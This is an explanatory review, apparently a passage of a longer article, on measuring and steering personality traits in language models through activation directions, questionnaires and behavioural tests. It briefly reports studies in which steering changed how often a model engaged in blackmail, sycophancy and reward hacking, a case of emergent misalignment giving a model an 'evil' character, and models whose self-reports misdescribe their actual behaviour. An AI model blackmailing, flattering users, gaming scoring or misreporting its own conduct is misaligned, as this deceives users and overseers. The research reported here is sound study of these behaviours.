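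Geng and colleagues also used the directions to assess new text. They ran quotations from 256 other fictional characters through the model and compared the resulting profiles with people's ratings. The median correlation over all 385 traits was 0.33, and 95% of the correlations were positive. Errors often occurred because the directions measured how the characters talk, which in fiction can differ from what they are like. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined.

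### Steering the Big Five

Geng and colleagues did not change any activations, and they describe their comparison as "structural and not causal". Other researchers have tried to steer models along Big Five directions, with mixed results.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. They used the explanations as character descriptions and recorded the model's activations as it answered unrelated questions in character. They then regressed the trait scores on these activations, which gave one direction per trait. The directions separated adjectives associated with high levels of each trait from those associated with low levels, so they applied beyond the questionnaire items.

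In the steering test, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. As the researchers increased the steering towards extraversion, the model switched from introverted statements to extraverted ones. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect in either direction. Steering also had little effect when the model wrote freely, for example about a difficult decision, although the researchers judged this by reading the outputs without scoring them.

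The weak effect on open text may be due to the steering method, which changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt. In a forced choice the answer follows immediately, but over a long response the effect can fade. Zeng and colleagues instead steer throughout the response, and in Qwen3 8B they could amplify 16 of 19 general traits, a set that includes the Big Five.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports stronger control, with trait levels rising almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. It then tests whether steering one trait changes the others as human research would suggest. In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. No model showed all of these relations. In ten models, steering either agreeableness or conscientiousness changed the other as expected, but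 only one model showed the expected effects in both directions between neuroticism and conscientiousness.

The mismatch is weaker evidence against human-like traits than it may seem, because correlations between people need not hold within one person. Still, it shows that human-like geometry does not guarantee human-like effects. The geometry also depends on the method. Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular directions, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five directions were not independent.

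Two other studies found effects beyond questionnaires. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steered models using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Models steered to be more agreeable did better on tasks about managing anger and slightly worse on tasks that required them to act for themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compared high and low levels of each trait on standard benchmarks. In 14 of 19 cases, the difference was in the direction expected from human research. If the cases were independent, at least 14 matches would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

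Such effects show that steering a model along a trait direction can change more than the wording of its self-descriptions, but they don't show that the model's position along that direction explains its behaviour without steering. Strong enough steering could make a model act anxious even if anxiety played no part in its normal behaviour.

### Where the default assistant sits

Studies of the default assistant come closer to measuring the model's own traits, because they record activations when the prompt assigns no character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed an average activation for each role. The main axis of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and analyst, and the default assistant lay almost at the analyst end. When they repeated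 the analysis with 240 traits, conscientious, methodical and calm were among those at the corresponding end of the main axis.

The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all the roles. Pushing models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities. Preventing activations from moving too far from that end reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play prompts designed to elicit them, without lowering scores on capability tests.

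The axis also affects Big Five self-descriptions. When Lu and colleagues added it to two base models completing the phrase "I would describe myself as", both used more agreeable words, such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also used fewer words for extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama used fewer for openness. The researchers conclude that the assistant builds on helpful human characters that the base models had already learned from text.

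Smaller studies suggest that models represent the assistant differently from the people they write about. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for features in Gemma 3 4B that make text more assistant-like when amplified. These features were partly active when the model played a role, but in the middle and later layers they were inactive when it wrote a story about someone else. The finding rests on very few features, eight at the early layer and two at the late one.

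G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written certain one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The further a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the lower the probability the model gave (r = −0.88). This evidence is correlational, but it fits the idea that the assistant has a special place among the characters a model can play.

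Even so, the assistant's position is not very stable. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant end in conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature, and that the latest user message predicted the position well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77). This drift does not rule out a disposition, since people also behave differently at a funeral and at a party. But one measurement in one kind of conversation is weak evidence of the model's usual level.

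The axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English computations had a cosine of 0.97. Nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts, and the model role-played less well in languages with little training text. But two Swahili computations had a cosine of 0.89, so random noise does not explain most of the difference.

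### From other people's traits to the model's own

A map of other people's traits is not yet a trait of the model, and the way researchers compute the directions makes this especially clear. Write the average activation under each prompt as the sum of a part that stays the same and a part that depends on the assigned trait:

high = c + t(high)

low = c + t(low)

v = high − low = t(high) − t(low)

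Any disposition the model brings to both prompts is in c, so it cancels. A very agreeable model and a very disagreeable one could therefore have identical trait directions. The Mantel correlations of 0.66 and 0.77 show how models organise traits when playing characters, but they contain no information about the level of any trait in the model itself.

The map also has some bearing on the model's own conduct. The best evidence comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters experienced 171 different emotions, and computed a direction for each emotion from those stories. They then asked Claude, as the assistant, to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction on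 the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions affected how often Claude engaged in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This is evidence against the objection that the steering changed how the activity sounded rather than how the assistant was disposed to choose. Because the directions came from stories about other characters, the model may well use the same concepts to predict a character in a novel and to produce its own replies.

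These emotion directions reflect whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, not the emotions of any particular individual over time, including the assistant. A high reading for "afraid" could concern the user, a character or the assistant, so a researcher has to establish which. A trait direction could be equally ambiguous, and a trait would also need to last much longer than an emotion.

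To link the map to the model's own behavior, researchers would first have to measure the model's position along a trait direction when the prompt describes nobody, and check that its average position is similar across many kinds of task. Even that would not be enough, because the errors with Little John and Aladdin suggest that a direction may pick up manner of speaking and miss personality. Assistants write politely, so a model's position could reflect that politeness rather than a trait.

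The next step would be to shift the model along the trait direction from its usual position to a neutral one and see whether its behavior changes. For conscientiousness, researchers could test whether a coding agent still checks its work and reports its own mistakes. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have the same effect, and the shift along the trait direction should also change the model's questionnaire answers. It would take a full mediation test to determine whether the direction carries the prompt's influence on those answers.

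Current steering studies mostly push models away from their defaults, so they do not explain those defaults. Zeng and colleagues found that steering hardly increased traits the models already showed strongly, such as patience. This is partly a ceiling effect, because they counted a trait as a default only if it scored at least 70 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. Subtracting a trait's direction would be more informative, but they did not do this systematically or compare their directions with random ones.

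Training may provide another link. Lu and colleagues cite the persona vectors work as evidence that later training shifts a model's character along trait directions, often in unexpected ways. Such a shift does not depend on a description in the prompt, so it is closer to a trait than anything in the role-play experiments. The Assistant Axis meets several of the requirements, because the default model has a measurable position on it and changing that position changes the model's behaviour. But the axis measures how much a model is acting as the assistant, and none of these studies has done the same for the default level of a Big Five trait.

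## Who counts as the respondent: models, personas or prompts

Factor analysis describes how the respondents in a sample differ from one another. Researchers agree on what a respondent is in a study of people, but in a study of language models they have to choose between models, personas and prompts. Much of the conflict over Big Five structure comes from that choice.

| Sample | What differs between respondents | What a factor describes |
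|---|---|---|
| Many models without a persona | Training | How models differ from one another |
| Many personas played by one model | The description in the prompt | How one model adjusts its answers to a character |
| Many runs of one model with the same prompt | Chance, and sometimes earlier answers | How one model's answers fluctuate |

Serapio-García and colleagues used personas and found orderly scales. Zierahn and colleagues used 244 models and found that four of the five traits merged. Peereboom and colleagues used repeated runs and found little usable structure. All three results could be correct, because each study used a different kind of respondent.

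Some researchers use personas because they add variation. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) randomly gave personas high, medium or low levels of the Big Five traits to make the answers as varied as possible. This suited the study's aim of relating the language of the answers to test scores. But if five factors were found in such data, they would partly reflect that design, as with the stories that Suh and colleagues used.

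### The same model in two samples

In the response model that Meyer and colleagues use, the covariance between forward and reverse answers is the bias variance minus the trait variance:

Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

Suppose one study has a single model play many personas, some shy and some outgoing, so the trait varies a lot. The bias toward agreeing with items varies little, because it comes from the same model each time. In a second study, the respondents are assistants that are all about equally outgoing but differ in this bias.

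| Sample | Trait variance | Bias variance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas in one model | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.82 |
| Similar assistants | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.67 |

These invented variances give almost the same correlations that Meyer and colleagues found for neuroticism in people and in models. The model that plays the personas could also be one of the assistants in the second study. Its answers would then look human in one sample but not in the other, even though the model had not changed.

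A bias that is the same for every persona has no variance, so it doesn't affect the covariance. A model that added half a point to every answer could still produce a human-like correlation across personas. Such a correlation therefore doesn't rule out response bias.

*Stable Personas* (2026) compared the effects of persona and model on questionnaire scores. Several models answered questions about ADHD symptoms as characters with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores and the choice of model for 0.3%. Another 6.8% came from differences between conversations under identical conditions. The researchers decided how different the characters were, so the 92.3% partly reflects the study's design. Even without the persona's share, the choice of model accounts for only about 4% of the remaining variance, close to the 3% that Zierahn and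 colleagues found without personas.

It is also unclear what counts as one respondent in a sample of models. Meyer and colleagues counted the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 separately because they are distinct trained systems. Shao and colleagues found nearly identical profiles for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but clearly different ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. On the main dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires, scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

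A brand name such as GPT or Gemini covers more than one respondent. Conversely, near-copies of a model make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If ten versions of one model share a quirk, those versions alone could produce much of a factor.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, which *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* illustrates with height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier than shorter people, and a growing child gets both taller and heavier. If the correlation between people is identical to the correlation within one person over time, the two variables are "ergodic", and researchers can draw conclusions about one person from data on many.

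Ergodicity can fail when two activities depend on the same resource. People with a lot of free time may both read and exercise more than busy people. But any one person can't spend the same hour on both, so the correlation within that person could be negative.

Peter Molenaar argues that researchers can generalise from differences between people to variation within a person only under very strict conditions, which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) reviews the evidence, including a study in which Molenaar and Campbell analysed each person's repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire separately. Some people's answers had two factors and others had three or four, and the items also loaded on the factors differently from person to person.

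Lundh also describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six data sets. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but the correlation within individuals varied widely, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports on people who did cognitive tasks for about half a year. It suggests that changes within a person mostly reflect short-term processes, while differences between people result from a much longer history of development. Similarly, differences between language models come from training, while differences between runs of one model come from the prompt and chance.

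Even if both analyses gave five factors, an item might relate to a trait differently within a person than between people. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a distinct problem. According to *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, many personality psychologists ignore the distinction between within-person and between-person structure and use factor analysis of a whole sample to study how individuals function.

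A factor found across 56 models is therefore not a property of any one of them. A factor found across personas is more plausibly a property of one model, because a single model gave all the answers, but that property is how the model responds to descriptions of people.

Repeated runs look most like the data from Molenaar and Campbell, although a model given the same prompt 100 times has no daily events to react to. Real people can have two, three or four factors when psychologists study them one at a time, so failing to find five factors in repeated runs of GPT-4 is poor evidence that it lacks a personality.

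### How stable one model's answers are

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used a test framework called PERSIST to collect more than two million responses from 25 open models. They gave the models the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire on dark traits, along with versions of both that they had adapted for language models. They put the items in 250 random orders, and in other tests they reworded each item in 100 ways or changed the persona.

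The researchers asked the items one after another in a single conversation. In most tests they set the temperature to 0, so the model always chose its most likely answer. Any effect of item order therefore had to come from the earlier questions and answers.

The order mattered even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, whose answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Adapting the items, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", made no clear difference. Reasoning before answering usually made the answers more variable, including in Claude models.

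Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for genuine consistency seems too strong. A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten item orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. If items changed independently, the average of nine such items would have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The figure could be higher, since one early answer may push several later ones in the same direction. But people also change their answers, and the study doesn't compare the models with people who answered the same items repeatedly.

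The order effect also disappears when each item has its own prompt. In a test with reworded items, 19 smaller models became less consistent when the conversation history was included, while the four largest became more consistent. PERSIST therefore partly measures how models react to their own earlier answers.

### The same questionnaire in several languages

In an early study, *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024) tested whether GPT-3 had one personality across languages by giving it a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in ten languages. They obtained 695 usable sets of answers across nine of the languages and none in Russian. On a seven-point scale, agreeableness averaged 6.13 in English but 3.17 in Spanish. Language accounted for 61% of the variance in agreeableness and 14% to 32% in the other traits.

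The relations between traits changed too. Extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.52 in the pooled data, 0.71 in Chinese and −0.33 in Korean. The Korean figure comes from only 29 sets of answers, so it could be due to chance. But judging by the averages for each language, roughly a third of the pooled covariance comes from differences between languages. Someone using only the pooled data would overestimate how closely the two traits go together within a typical language.

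Romero and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 had no consistent core personality. But the questionnaire they used has only two items per trait, one of them reverse-keyed. A model that agreed equally with "critical, quarrelsome" and "sympathetic, warm" would score 4 for agreeableness, and the French average was 3.95. Some of the differences may therefore reflect response bias or translation. GPT-3 is also several generations out of date.

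The profiles Shao and colleagues published in September 2026 are better evidence about recent models. Nine models answered 157 items five times in Chinese and five times in English, with each item in a separate request. Classifiers trained on four of the five runs identified the model that produced the remaining run about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained only on English answers identified models from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the other direction.

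The models therefore had recognisable but not identical signatures in the two languages. In Chinese, they tended to score higher on extraversion and on concern for loyalty and authority, and lower on agreeableness, openness and emotional stability. GPT-5.4 changed the least between the two languages.

A model can be recognisable by something other than traits. The pattern of items it failed to answer was alone enough to identify it 67% to 78% of the time, and a fixed response bias could also help identify it. The results don't contradict PERSIST either, because Shao and colleagues repeated identical, separate requests, while Tosato and colleagues changed what came earlier in a conversation. A model could easily be stable in one test and not in the other.

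### What could have the trait

If a model's answers do reflect a psychological trait, the main candidates for what has that trait are the weights, the default assistant, a persona and a conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss a similar philosophical question about which processes and outputs of language models belong to the same mind, if there is one. They allow that no single answer may be correct.

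The weights, a model's learned parameters, could count as the respondent because they are the same in every conversation with the model. They are also the most likely source of the signatures that Kriegmair and Wulff found when ten models rated words.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate partly because it behaves wildly differently in different contexts. That is less of a problem for traits than for minds, because a disposition can depend on conditions. Salt is soluble even when it is dry. A set of weights could also be disposed to reply kindly when no character is assigned and cruelly when the prompt asks for a villain. But then a single agreeableness score would describe the weights under only one of those conditions.

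The default assistant avoids this difficulty. It is specific enough to have one score, and it appears in a huge number of conversations. Meyer and colleagues studied models in their default state because that is most relevant to how people use them, although they say that what makes a "model individual" is an open question. Developers also shape this character on purpose. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a constitution that describes a character and a set of values. The main difficulty with treating the default assistant as the respondent is that no prompt is completely neutral. The language alone changes the profile, and Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the assistant during some conversations.

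A persona can be more stable than the default assistant. In PERSIST, models answered more consistently when they played a Buddhist monk. In *Stable Personas*, scores depended on the character and hardly at all on which model played it. Beckmann and Butlin also cite emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives it an "evil" character in unrelated contexts. This suggests that models have coherent characters available, and that a small amount of training can select one.

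Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions of the persona view. In the first, the candidate mind is a stretch of a single conversation during which the model keeps the same persona. In the second, it includes every conversation in which the same model has that persona. The second version suits traits better, because a trait should appear in many situations. Both versions require personas to be fairly distinct and stable inside the model, but the evidence for this is still preliminary.

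*This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that being able to activate a disposition repeatedly does not unite the computations into one lasting subject. A psychologist who only wants to predict behaviour may not need such a subject. But if any capable model can play a calm monk, the monk's calm is little evidence of what the particular model is like.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates the idea with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts even though machines around the world run it. On this view, the same entity can continue even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

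Jonathan Birch objects that hardly anything except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that models also reuse internal results from earlier tokens. By their count, 64,000 connections to earlier tokens contribute to Llama 3 70B's prediction at the 101st token. They think this supports a narrower candidate than Chalmers's, one model running in one conversation. This candidate ends if the model changes.

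Conversations affect questionnaire answers, as the order effects in PERSIST show. Memory functions could extend these effects across chats with the same user. Fedorinina and colleagues had 15 people complete 11 questionnaires and then give the same questionnaires to the chatbots they regularly used. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88. The researchers see this as a sign that chatbots adapt to their users. But almost everyone scores low on some scales, which can make even unrelated profiles correlate. If the chatbots had adapted, each person should match their own chatbot better than they match other people's.

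A single conversation is a poor choice of respondent for most traits, because it may last only a few minutes and cover one topic. When people say that Claude is more agreeable than GPT, they usually mean the default assistants across many conversations. Testing that claim requires a sample of ordinary conversations with each assistant, and adding more personas to one model would not help.

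## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

If a language model has a disposition, the disposition should show in the model's behaviour as well as in its self-description. For example, a coding assistant that describes itself as thorough should check its work more often than one that doesn't describe itself that way. Whether scores predict behaviour also matters in practice, because a questionnaire takes far less work to run than a large set of behavioural tests.

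Serapio-García and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they generated, but the same persona prompt shaped both. Later studies have tested models without personas, or on tasks that do not ask the model to play a character.

### How well traits predict behaviour in people

People's traits predict single actions only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20. Stated intentions correlate more strongly with behaviour, at about 0.47, because they concern the same action the researcher later observes.

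Traits predict averages better than single acts. If a trait correlates at r with each of k actions, and the actions correlate at c with one another, its correlation with their average is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With r = 0.20, c = 0.10 and 20 actions, this comes to 0.53. This helps explain why McCrae and Costa found correlations as high as 0.62 between people's self-descriptions and ratings by their peers, who had seen them act many times. A study of a model's behaviour in one card game should therefore find a correlation of about 0.20 at best, while a study that averages over many conversations should find a higher one.

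### Card games, conformity and stereotypes

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that some cards win points and others lose them, then chose how many to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it an opposing opinion and asked again. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations between words and whether the model's confidence in its factual answers was accurate and consistent.

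They also compared models at different stages of training and found that instruction tuning and related methods made the trait scores more stable and strengthened the correlations between traits. Extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness rose together, while neuroticism fell. The researchers compare this pattern with human data, but a general tendency to give desirable answers would also produce it, and may have done so in the study of 244 models.

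The scores were a poor guide to behaviour. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance, so the scores may have some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links were in the direction expected from human research, which is about what chance would produce. This makes the scores useless for anyone who relies on the human meaning of the traits. The largest Qwen model was the main exception. The version of *The Personality Illusion* presented at ICML 2026 covers 18 models and reaches the same conclusion.

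The researchers then assigned personas to the model and checked whether its scores or its behaviour revealed them. They used logistic regression, in which a coefficient b means that a rise of one standard deviation in a measure multiplies the odds that the model had a persona by e^b. For self-reported agreeableness, b was between 3.6 and 4.4, which multiplies the odds by 37 to 81. For sycophancy, b was between −0.05 and 0.32, which multiplies them by 0.95 to 1.38. A persona with high self-regulation was also obvious in the questionnaire but undetectable in the card game.

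This is good evidence that a persona can change a model's self-description much more than its choices. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because a kind character has no particular reason to change its mind about a moral dilemma. *The Personality Illusion* also concludes that models lack intrinsic goals and consistent internal states. The results cannot establish that, because a model could behave consistently in ways its questionnaire answers do not reflect.

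### Questionnaires and everyday requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* replaces psychological tasks with 104 requests that people had sent to chatbots, advice columns or online forums, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed short questionnaires and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that trait.

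The researchers calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce these replies:

score for a trait = average over requests of the mean log P(reply | request)

The average includes only the replies that express the trait. The researchers ranked the five traits by score and compared this ranking with the model's ranking on the BFI. The average correlation was 0.26. With a ten-item version of the BFI, it was 0.11, although the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Correlations for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but with only five traits to rank, no single model's result means much.

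The items also stopped grouping by trait. On the BFI, an item's trait explained 49% of the variance in a model's item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained no more than chance. One would expect a generally agreeable model to favour agreeable replies to many different requests.

One reason for this difference may be that models can identify what a questionnaire item measures. When the researchers asked models whether an item matched the definition of a trait, accuracy was 0.83 for the BFI and 0.09 for the requests and replies, on an index where 1 is perfect. The researchers also rewrote the BFI items to hide the trait. For example, "Is talkative" became a statement about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance explained by the traits fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models.

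Rewriting can also make an item a worse measure of its trait. For example, someone who keeps talking when everyone else has finished may be inconsiderate as well as extraverted. Still, agreement between the questionnaires and the replies rose slightly after the rewriting, which would be surprising if the new items were simply worse.

The reply scores are also flawed because they average probabilities over different requests. Longer replies are less probable whatever they express, so a trait whose replies happen to be long will get a low score in every model. Dividing by length did not remove the gap between the two kinds of profile, but it does not correct for unusual wording or subjects, which also make replies less probable. Comparing replies to the same request would have been a cleaner test.

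The replies have some value as a measure, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would identify with, even among participants whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to traits. But participants judged whether a reply resembled their own thinking, which is closer to another self-report than to a record of what they would write.

### A questionnaire written for language models

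All of these studies used human traits, so the questionnaires might have failed because models differ from one another in other ways. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tests this possibility with 300 new items about what assistants do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Other items concern refusing requests, agreeing with users, apologising and adding disclaimers.

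Contreras gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each item had its own conversation. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and an exploratory factor analysis of these gave five factors, which kept 100 of the items:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the request
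- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- Guardedness: caution and refusing ambiguous requests
- Boldness: originality, confidence and having opinions
- Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

To check that the factors were stable, Contreras analysed runs 1 to 15 and runs 16 to 30 separately and compared the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two lists of loadings. Two factors are conventionally considered equivalent at 0.95 or above, and all five reached at least 0.957. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93. However, both halves came from the same 25 models, so the agreement shows that these models answer consistently, but not that new models would give the same factors. Without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.61. A five-factor confirmatory model also fitted poorly (CFI = 0.53).

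The factors do not match the Big Five. No correlation between a factor and a BFI trait was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the largest had an absolute value of 0.53. But with 25 models, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so some overlap is possible.

For the behavioural test, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of the same five qualities on a sample of 300 responses. Three AI judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every response except those from their own company's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

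| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The upper limit is close to the 0.20 that psychologists expect between a trait and a single behaviour. But each model's score combined a median of 37 ratings of responses to several prompts, so the correlation should be higher than 0.20 if the models' self-reports were about as accurate as people's.

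Noisy ratings explain little of the shortfall. People and AI judges agreed reasonably well about how the models behaved, and agreed best about guardedness, where the self-reports did not predict behavior at all. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself just below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

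Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is 0.40, or 0.71 after correction for measurement error, but the interval around the uncorrected figure runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The self-reports hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) but were somewhat better at predicting how often it offered further help (0.35), so they may reflect unrequested extras more than length. Nearly all the verbosity items are forward-keyed, so a habit of agreeing could also affect the scores.

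On responsiveness, the models' self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings much better than the human ratings. The correlation with the judges remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One explanation is that the judges and the tested models learned similar ideas of what a good assistant is like. The difference between the AI and human results was only just significant (p = 0.04), without correction for the other factors, and on verbosity the self-reports were closer to the human ratings. Even so, a company that checked its models' self-descriptions only against AI judges could easily conclude that they were accurate.

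### When stated intentions match behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a later paper by much of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, argues that the Big Five were the wrong tool. It compares them with the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control lead to an intention, which leads to an action. For example, a Big Five item asks whether the respondent is cautious in general, while the corresponding intention item asks whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific game.

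The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks like those in the earlier study. To get varied answers from each model, they combined three temperatures, three random seeds and three system prompts. For each task, they asked the model about two opposed policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and measured how well its behaviour fitted each one. They gave the questionnaire either before the task in the same conversation or in a separate conversation.

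| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The figures are average correlations within each model. They use attitudes for the honesty task and intentions for the other tasks. In the same conversation, the average excluding the implicit bias task was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. The average using the best Big Five trait for each of the remaining three tasks was 0.06 to 0.07.

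Answering a questionnaire can change the behaviour it is meant to predict when that behaviour is tested in the same conversation. In tests of sycophancy, several models almost never gave in to the opposing opinion after answering questions about independent judgement, but the same models changed their answers 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between scores and behaviour. Giving the models personas did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

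The results for implicit bias and honesty are harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Suppose a model rates avoiding bias highly, gives a middling rating to following its first reaction, and makes the same stereotyped associations every time. Its behaviour then fits the policy it rated lower, which gives a negative correlation even though the behaviour never changes. The paper interprets the negative correlation as a sign that stronger intentions to avoid bias go with more bias. But when the researchers used the raw bias scores and measured how they changed between policies, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16). A fixed preference for one policy could produce the positive correlation for honesty in the same way.

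The card game result passes this check. When the researchers compared changes in intention between the two policies with changes in the number of cards turned over, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46. The correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.02. The card game result is therefore the best evidence that a specific self-report can predict what a model does, at least while the questionnaire is still in the conversation.

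### Why the Big Five reached only 0.06 to 0.07

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that poor reliability cannot be the reason, because the BFI had alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 when the models played personas, about the same as in people. But the correlations of 0.06 to 0.07 come from the runs without personas, in which the alphas were lower. For the four traits used to predict behaviour, they averaged between 0.61 and 0.72. This difference is still too small to matter much. If agreeableness had an alpha of 0.61 instead of the human 0.79, a correlation of 0.20 would fall only to

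0.20 × √(0.61 / 0.79) = 0.18

The choice of respondents is probably more important. The correlations compare runs of one model that differ only in temperature, seed and the wording of the system prompt. None of these changes should make a model much more or less agreeable, so there is little variation in the trait that could predict behaviour. The human figure of 0.20 comes from comparing different people. Intention scores varied more because the researchers asked about two opposed policies.

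Results are less uniform when different models are compared. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, as one would expect from people, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63 (p = 0.003). But more open models showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern. With 11 models and eight combinations of trait and task, one or two strong results could be due to chance. The researchers say that self-reports could help in choosing between models, a much more favourable conclusion than 0.06 suggests.

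### Wrong traits, wrong tasks or trained self-descriptions

Changing the constructs has not made questionnaire scores reliably predict behaviour, although the Big Five may well be the wrong constructs for language models. Contreras's items describe the kind of behaviour that the raters judged, but the average correlation between scores and ratings was only 0.09. Asking about intentions predicted behaviour better, mostly because the model could still see its own answers.

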